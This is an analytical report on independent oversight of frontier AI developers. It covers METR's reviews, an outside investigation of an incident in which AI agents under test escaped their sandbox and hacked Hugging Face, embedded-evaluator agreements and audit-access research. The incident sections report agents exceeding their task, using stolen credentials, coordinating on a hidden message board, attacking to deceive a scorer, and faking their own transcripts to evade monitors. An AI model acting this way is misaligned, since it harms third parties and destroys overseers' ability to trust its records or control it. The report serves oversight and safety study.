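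Mowshowitz argues that the unpublished results for internal models rule out the claim that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim, he says. He also points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore have an estimate of the current speed but much less evidence about whether it will last.

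Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as the general reasons for showing some safety information only to evaluators, who then publish their reasoned conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

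Concern about speeding up progress elsewhere is a better reason for redaction than commercial secrecy alone, because faster progress would add to the risk METR was assessing. But the two reasons cover much of the same information, and an outsider cannot tell which of them justified a particular redaction. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, so a second evaluator with the same access would be a useful check even if everyone trusted METR completely.

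## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR has also used confidential evidence to investigate a past incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

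### Terms of the investigation

On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. On July 29, it agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and announced it the same day (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement made it hard for OpenAI to end the investigation unnoticed, whereas companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot could withdraw without the public knowing.

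Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

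The investigators also could not query the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test to see what triggered the behaviour.

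Both sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would work.

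METR had recently called for a much broader investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to find out whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. A narrow start was therefore reasonable, but it left OpenAI to assess the countermeasures.

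### Finding the missing transcripts

The agents had communicated through an improvised message board, hidden in a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. The investigators worked from a copy of the board and from transcripts of the agents' runs, including the raw chain of thought. They received much more of this material as the investigation went on.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Completeness |
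|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | about 80, then about 285 | about 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 1.2 million | Authors found for 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack |
| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | Authors found for about 99 of 100 sampled messages |

OpenAI had collected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 about Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found three of the 15. OpenAI later found six, and traced about a quarter of a larger sample of around 300. By each of these counts, most of the relevant activity was missing.

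The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data on August 3, but offered to publish without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting everything would take much longer. After the investigators reported in a later draft how much was missing, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It used a simple rule to select them, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location. Investigators can work out what a rule like this might miss, which is much harder when the developer chooses data based on its own view of what matters.

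Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of that activity. For 99 successes in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, so the estimate of well over 95% is reasonable but slightly too confident.

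The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had kept to the two days originally planned.

### AI agents as analysts

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially as many were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, picked out excerpts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked this analysis where they could.

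The investigators reported errors by their analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

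Some of the results also depended on how Sol applied a definition. It classified at least 20% of the agents as interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of their searches.

The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both points seem right. Simple measurements were easier to verify. When OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, the investigators' estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. For judgements about motive or deception, a second model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI would find it hard to accept sending raw transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a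 model with public weights on its own computers.

### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but it redacted some figures about the launches, so readers of the investigation cannot calculate the exact share that used the board. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000, the share was between 1% and 6%.

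Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was running no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

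The evidence for this motive includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

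The agents often acknowledged in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task. A few had ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Sol found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could learn from the results. Occasionally, they did this after considerable pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

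At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked commands or outputs. In the most advanced version, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, and no agent that had managed to edit earlier parts of its transcript. More sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

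OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while the investigators put more weight on fooling the scorer. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Sol's labels imply that at least 86 of the 100 agents had both motives, but it affects the choice of remedy. Keeping solutions off the internet would help with agents that want answers. Agents that want to deceive a grader may also try to deceive any other system that reads their transcripts.

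The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Yet the investigators found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. If they use the same ones, OpenAI's statement is wrong or needs qualification, and its plan to rely more on automated monitoring has a weakness that OpenAI has not acknowledged.

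OpenAI's report also covers the subjects it had excluded from the outside investigation. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on this failure to act on earlier signs.

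OpenAI also had better evidence about the impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which strongly supports the view that agents cheated because they were given unsolvable tasks. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of OpenAI's investigation, but the METR and Redwood team had no mandate to check OpenAI's account of its training or its response.

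### Redactions and changes of emphasis

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They submitted six drafts between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI responded four times with comments, redactions or both.

The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and noted where they were unsure what the agent had meant, but readers cannot compare these passages with the originals. OpenAI also removed details about the agents' budgets, how their computing environments reset, and how it had trained and used the internal model.

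In response to OpenAI's other comments, the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They published a dated history of the drafts but did not list these changes. A change of emphasis can affect a reader's impression as much as a redaction, but readers can't see where it was made. METR had handled this better in its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report by publishing both versions.

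The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The noted redactions may therefore be important. For example, the missing information about how OpenAI trained the internal model could help explain why the model behaved as it did.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which judgements were affected, and the same worry will arise whenever investigators need a developer's invitation.

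A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted legislation to compel companies that would not agree.

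### What outsiders could contest

Other researchers can use the investigation to challenge OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and propose remedies. For example, they might hypothesise that fewer agents would tamper with their transcripts if the instructions accurately explained how scoring works. Testing this on the internal model would require OpenAI's help. Outsiders could test it on the public version of Sol, but its safeguards would probably block much of the relevant behaviour, and Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

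OpenAI's claims about its remedies are harder to contest. It says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. To check this, an outsider would need the monitor and the incident transcripts, plus a large set of ordinary transcripts to measure false alarms. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour, so detecting this incident would be weak evidence that the monitor would detect a different one.

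An alert is also useless if staff let the run continue, as they did on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Its records of alerts and pauses would show whether staff comply.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It did not give the original rate or the number of runs with this claim, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty of the result.

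Some doubts could be resolved only if someone other than OpenAI held the logs. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

The record also has a gap before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the system. OpenAI told the investigators that the replacement had erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage. The investigators saw one transcript from that earlier period and otherwise relied on OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps. A custodian with a copy of the old storage could have let them check this themselves. Hugging Face has its own logs, which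 OpenAI does not control, but they record what reached Hugging Face's servers, not the agents' reasoning.

Independent custody would mean copying the logs as soon as a company discovers an incident and letting investigators decide what to search. OpenAI has since promised to allow evaluators to work inside the company, and they might be able to supervise the copying. OpenAI could reasonably object to the copy leaving its premises, because the logs contain stolen credentials, details of security flaws and other people's private data. A simpler option would be to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs with a third party. Investigators could use it to detect any later alteration without the contents being disclosed, but not to confirm that the logs were complete to begin with.

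## Evaluators placed inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in a developer's offices and on its systems, usually for weeks or months. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had a similar arrangement for six days, but they could not search OpenAI's systems and had to spend part of that time working out which transcripts were missing. A longer stay leaves more time to notice such gaps. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators also argue that a review at the end of development cannot detect behaviour that appears only during training or internal use.

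Developers had mostly wanted outsiders to check their own conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator placed inside the company could also look for problems it has made no claims about, if the contract allows it.

### From the pledges to the negotiations

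On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, he wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day and promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

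These promises covered both access and publication, and each is weak without the other. If the company selects what evaluators see, they may in good faith publish a report that is misleadingly reassuring, even when they are free to publish anything. Full access may not let them warn anyone if they need the company's consent to publish.

Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. A developer can retaliate without suing, for example by inviting a different evaluator after an unwelcome report.

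At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how the evaluations should work, so a company could presumably satisfy it with far less than Altman had promised.

In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

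Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, which leaves open that it fit some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides built a working relationship.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Redaction can still give OpenAI a good deal of control, since a conclusion is hard to defend without its evidence. Similarly, a contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the evaluator's freedom depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

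The companies also worried that embedded staff might carry secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would do little harm if it applied to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would quickly exhaust the supply of qualified evaluators. METR, for example, published its review of Anthropic's automated research only 11 days before OpenAI named METR as an assessor. Observers could do more harm, because employees are less likely to criticise their company to evaluators while a colleague is listening.

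### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, METR and Transluce, are non-profits that had already examined OpenAI's models. The others are Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

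| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Covert subversion of oversight | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers, number not reported | Not reported | Number not reported; OpenAI must approve them |
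| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, with checkpoints | "Deep access" to internal models | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, training transcripts, flagged behaviour | "Deep access" to internal systems | Training and test transcripts, monitoring records | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
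| Contact with employees | People OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | None, under METR's usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
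| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only |
| Dispute route | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

Apollo's pilot is by far the largest whose size is public. Six people working for four months have roughly 500 working days between them, against 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident on site. They will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

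1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This is a better design than an open invitation to look around because OpenAI has to make specific statements that Apollo could refute. There are reasons to doubt the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put a grader's preferences above the user's instructions during reinforcement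 learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to confirm, because one hidden counterexample would refute it. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If OpenAI's staff had run ten million sessions over the same period, up to about 3,000 could contain an attempt. This estimate assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it read. Anthropic's first search of its own records, over 141,000 transcripts, missed a real break-in. Searching for suspicious sessions would be more efficient than random sampling, but Apollo can look only at the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

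METR has more freedom over a narrower subject. OpenAI says that METR will set its own priorities within the largest reinforcement-learning run to date and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to query checkpoints from different stages of the run, which outsiders can rarely do. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and common in a later one, METR can search the training transcripts in between for what the company was rewarding. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this because OpenAI had excluded the origins of the behaviour from the terms of their investigation. METR will still be unable to tell whether a problem is unique to this run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

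Goodfire's arrangement looks more like a consultancy, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Its researchers will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. But Goodfire may be the best placed of the four to get a fix adopted, because it can trace a fault, suggest a change in training and help OpenAI check whether the change worked. Outsiders will learn only what Goodfire and OpenAI decide to publish.

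Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and to safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe enough. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the available models, and the results could show that OpenAI's tests miss a behaviour.

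The six-week pilot, starting in early December, runs through the holidays into mid-January. Transluce treats it as preparation for a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That would be the most useful part for anyone interested in the company's conduct, because even a good test protects nobody if the people deciding on release ignore it. Transluce and OpenAI have yet to settle the details.

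### Conversations with employees

Access to employees matters because they know what the documents leave out. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She thought that only two of the four assessors would really be allowed to talk to employees.

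Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. This gives the company a chance to stop an accidental leak, but it also means an employee with a private concern cannot discuss it with Apollo in any detail without the company knowing.

What an approved employee says is subject to another condition. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI confirms it in an attestation, or if Apollo can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week during training. There are three possible outcomes:

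- OpenAI attests that the monitor failed, and Apollo can publish the fact.
- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds a week-long gap in the monitoring records and publishes on that basis, subject to redaction.
- OpenAI declines and Apollo has no access to the records. Apollo can report that the company refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

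Some rule like this is sensible because engineers can be mistaken and a casual remark is not proof. But when OpenAI also controls the records that could corroborate a conversation, it effectively decides whether that conversation counts as evidence. Readers may struggle to interpret a refusal, since the company could be protecting a trade secret or hiding a failure, or nobody may have had time to check. Refusals would be more informative if the final report briefly listed how many attestations Apollo requested and on what subjects.

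### The right to describe limits

Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its reports will cover the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or because of security risks or intellectual property, and can ask for redactions that remove the evidence behind a conclusion. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable.

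That last promise is difficult to enforce, because the most damaging evidence about a model will often also contain real trade secrets. The right to describe limits therefore matters more. If Apollo writes that it found no subversion during internal use, readers need to know whether it searched nearly everything or only two weeks of one model's activity. Transluce has a similar right and promises more specifically to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

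These disclosures are a clear improvement on the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which let companies withdraw without readers being told. Readers now learn that something is missing, and sometimes how much it matters, but not what it is.

### Results about internal-only models

The most restrictive term in Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing any results related to models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, though Transluce will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests fail to catch such a model deceiving its users, Transluce cannot say so publicly unless it finds the same failure in a released model.

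This sort of evidence would also matter most for an internal model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published extensive findings about the model's behaviour, with redactions. Transluce's terms in November were therefore stricter than those OpenAI had accepted three months earlier, after a serious incident.

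OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what its unreleased models can do from competitors. Delaying publication would protect much of that interest. Transluce could, for instance, publish a result once the model is released, or after a fixed period if it never is. Transluce did not say in its announcement whether it may report on a model that OpenAI releases after the pilot ends.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, so this is better than appealing to the people who made the original decision. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce's terms do not require the committee to tell the public what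 it has learned.

### Three dismissals in October

In October, while the talks about embedded evaluation were still under way, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them said their dismissal was linked to their communication with evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

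The two accounts may not conflict, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something useful. In that case, whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the employees shared, whether the evaluators had clearance to receive it, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches elsewhere in the company. None of this is public, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

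In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking candidly to evaluators. Someone Apollo wants to interview now has to consider whether a candid answer could get them fired, and even if OpenAI approves the conversation, they may not know exactly which facts they can share. Clear written permission for approved employees would help, as would a promise not to discipline anyone for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith. The open letter also demands protection from retaliation. Employees' legal protection is a separate matter and depends on state law.

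### How far this is from employee-level access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and few people outside OpenAI think the November terms provide it. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Von Arx objected to the narrow scope of the assessments and the lack of access to Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work.

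Chat messages would help assessors answer some of their most important questions. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board on June 27 and decided not to stop them. A formal report might have recorded that decision, but the doubts and disagreements behind it would more likely have appeared in chat. Full access to Slack would also expose personal messages, legal advice and plans for unrelated products. OpenAI could avoid most of this by opening only the assessed teams' channels or letting assessors search for terms related to a particular incident.

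Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, and criticises the company for offering assessors very different amounts of time and access. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms are reasonable when assessors study different questions, since a team studying training runs has little use for the records needed to study release decisions. The objection about control is stronger, because OpenAI could keep assessors away from a known weakness without telling them it exists.

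OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and outsiders could not previously use much of this material, but OpenAI's response does not explain why Altman promised more.

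Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI did not have to run them, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning the September 12 pledge. The omission could be innocent, but if OpenAI intends to be judged by the accord, it has chosen the less demanding of its two promises.

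METR had described a more ambitious standard in October, when it proposed a method for assessing the alignment of unreleased models and understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, evaluators would ideally get about the same code and infrastructure as staff who research similar problems, such as the code for training models and the tools for running simulations. This definition is more practical than "employee-like" because it excludes anything an ordinary safety researcher at the company would not see.

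OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal. It lists METR's access as checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run. With these, METR can observe what the model did and test hypotheses about its behaviour. If it also had the training code and simulation tools, METR could test a remedy itself instead of recommending one and relying on OpenAI to try it. It could change a reward, rerun part of the training on a small scale and check whether the misbehaviour disappeared.

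The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a second standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document its own operating conditions in its final report. METR's proposal can help readers judge whether an assessment went deep enough, while a common format such as AEF-1 makes it easier to compare who controlled the text, the staff and the evidence in different assessments. The existence of AEF-1 also slightly weakens OpenAI's answer, though the company may have meant that nobody has agreed on a standard specifically for embedded work. No developer has to follow either document.

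### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators, but it has published fewer details than OpenAI. In September it named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reported that the two companies were still working out what Faculty could access and how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

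| Term | What Anthropic and Faculty have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Duration and staff | Not reported |
| Models, records and contact with employees | Under discussion in October |
| Payment | Not reported |
| Redaction and publication | Under discussion in October; Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
| Dispute route | Not reported |

Anthropic distinguishes between old and new partners. If it treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it can approve Faculty's first reports before anyone else reads them, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". A probationary period makes some sense for people who have never handled the company's secrets. But new evaluators are also the most anxious to be invited back, so they are the most likely to soften criticism when the company has to approve the text. During this period, Anthropic could limit its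 approval to redactions, as METR has asked developers to do in its own reviews.

METR's heavily redacted November report on the pace of research at Anthropic is the closest thing to a result from deeper access there. An embedded team would presumably face redactions more often, because it would see more material that the company wants to protect.

### Money and other interests

All the embedded evaluators have ties to the companies, though the ties vary considerably. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI provides their computing power, devices and workspace. Computing power can be worth more than salaries. The Hugging Face investigators received about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day spent at OpenAI. A non-profit could hardly pay that from donations for long, so it may depend on the developer even if it refuses payment.

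Apollo, which will now assess training at OpenAI, has already worked with the company to stress-test training methods designed to prevent scheming. That experience should help it ask better questions, but may also make it reluctant to find that the earlier work missed something. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and developers of AI agents are obvious potential customers.

Goodfire has the most complicated position. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about its independence, but a company that has discussed such a sum with OpenAI has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round of April 2025, so OpenAI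 has given "deep access" to a firm in which its closest competitor has invested. This makes OpenAI's worry about leaks easier to understand.

Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. A damaging report from Faculty could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to clients. Faculty might manage this conflict with a separate reporting line and a published right to release findings without Accenture's approval, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

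OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, during which an evaluator may not take certain other work. Such rules address the risk that an individual might profit from a secret or a favourable finding, but they do less about the evaluator's need for continued access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

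## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Evaluators and developers have argued about access for years with little evidence of how much each kind improves an audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that testing only a model's inputs and outputs is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). Later proposals for deeper access drew heavily on that paper. The debate did not settle whether auditors could make up for having less access by doing more testing.

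In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied an auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power, and recorded how well the audit worked with each combination.

### How the experiments work

A small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It takes whatever information the auditor would have, such as a model's replies, and gives a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues measure computing power by the number of parameters in the probe, the adjustable values it learns in training. The procedure is the same for every task:

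1. Choose a combination of resources, for example the text of 100 replies and a probe with 2,000 parameters.
2. Train the probe on labelled examples, for which the researchers already know the right answer.
3. Score the probe on examples it has not encountered.
4. Repeat this 64 times with different random draws, then move on to the next combination.
5. Draw a line through all the combinations that achieve the same score.

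That line is a level curve, like a contour on a map. If one curve passes through both a combination with little access and many queries and a combination with more access and few queries, the auditor could replace access with queries and do equally well. If the curve runs parallel to one axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

Two of the tasks use a score called AUROC. For lie detection, AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The fairness task uses the average size of the error instead, so a lower score is better.

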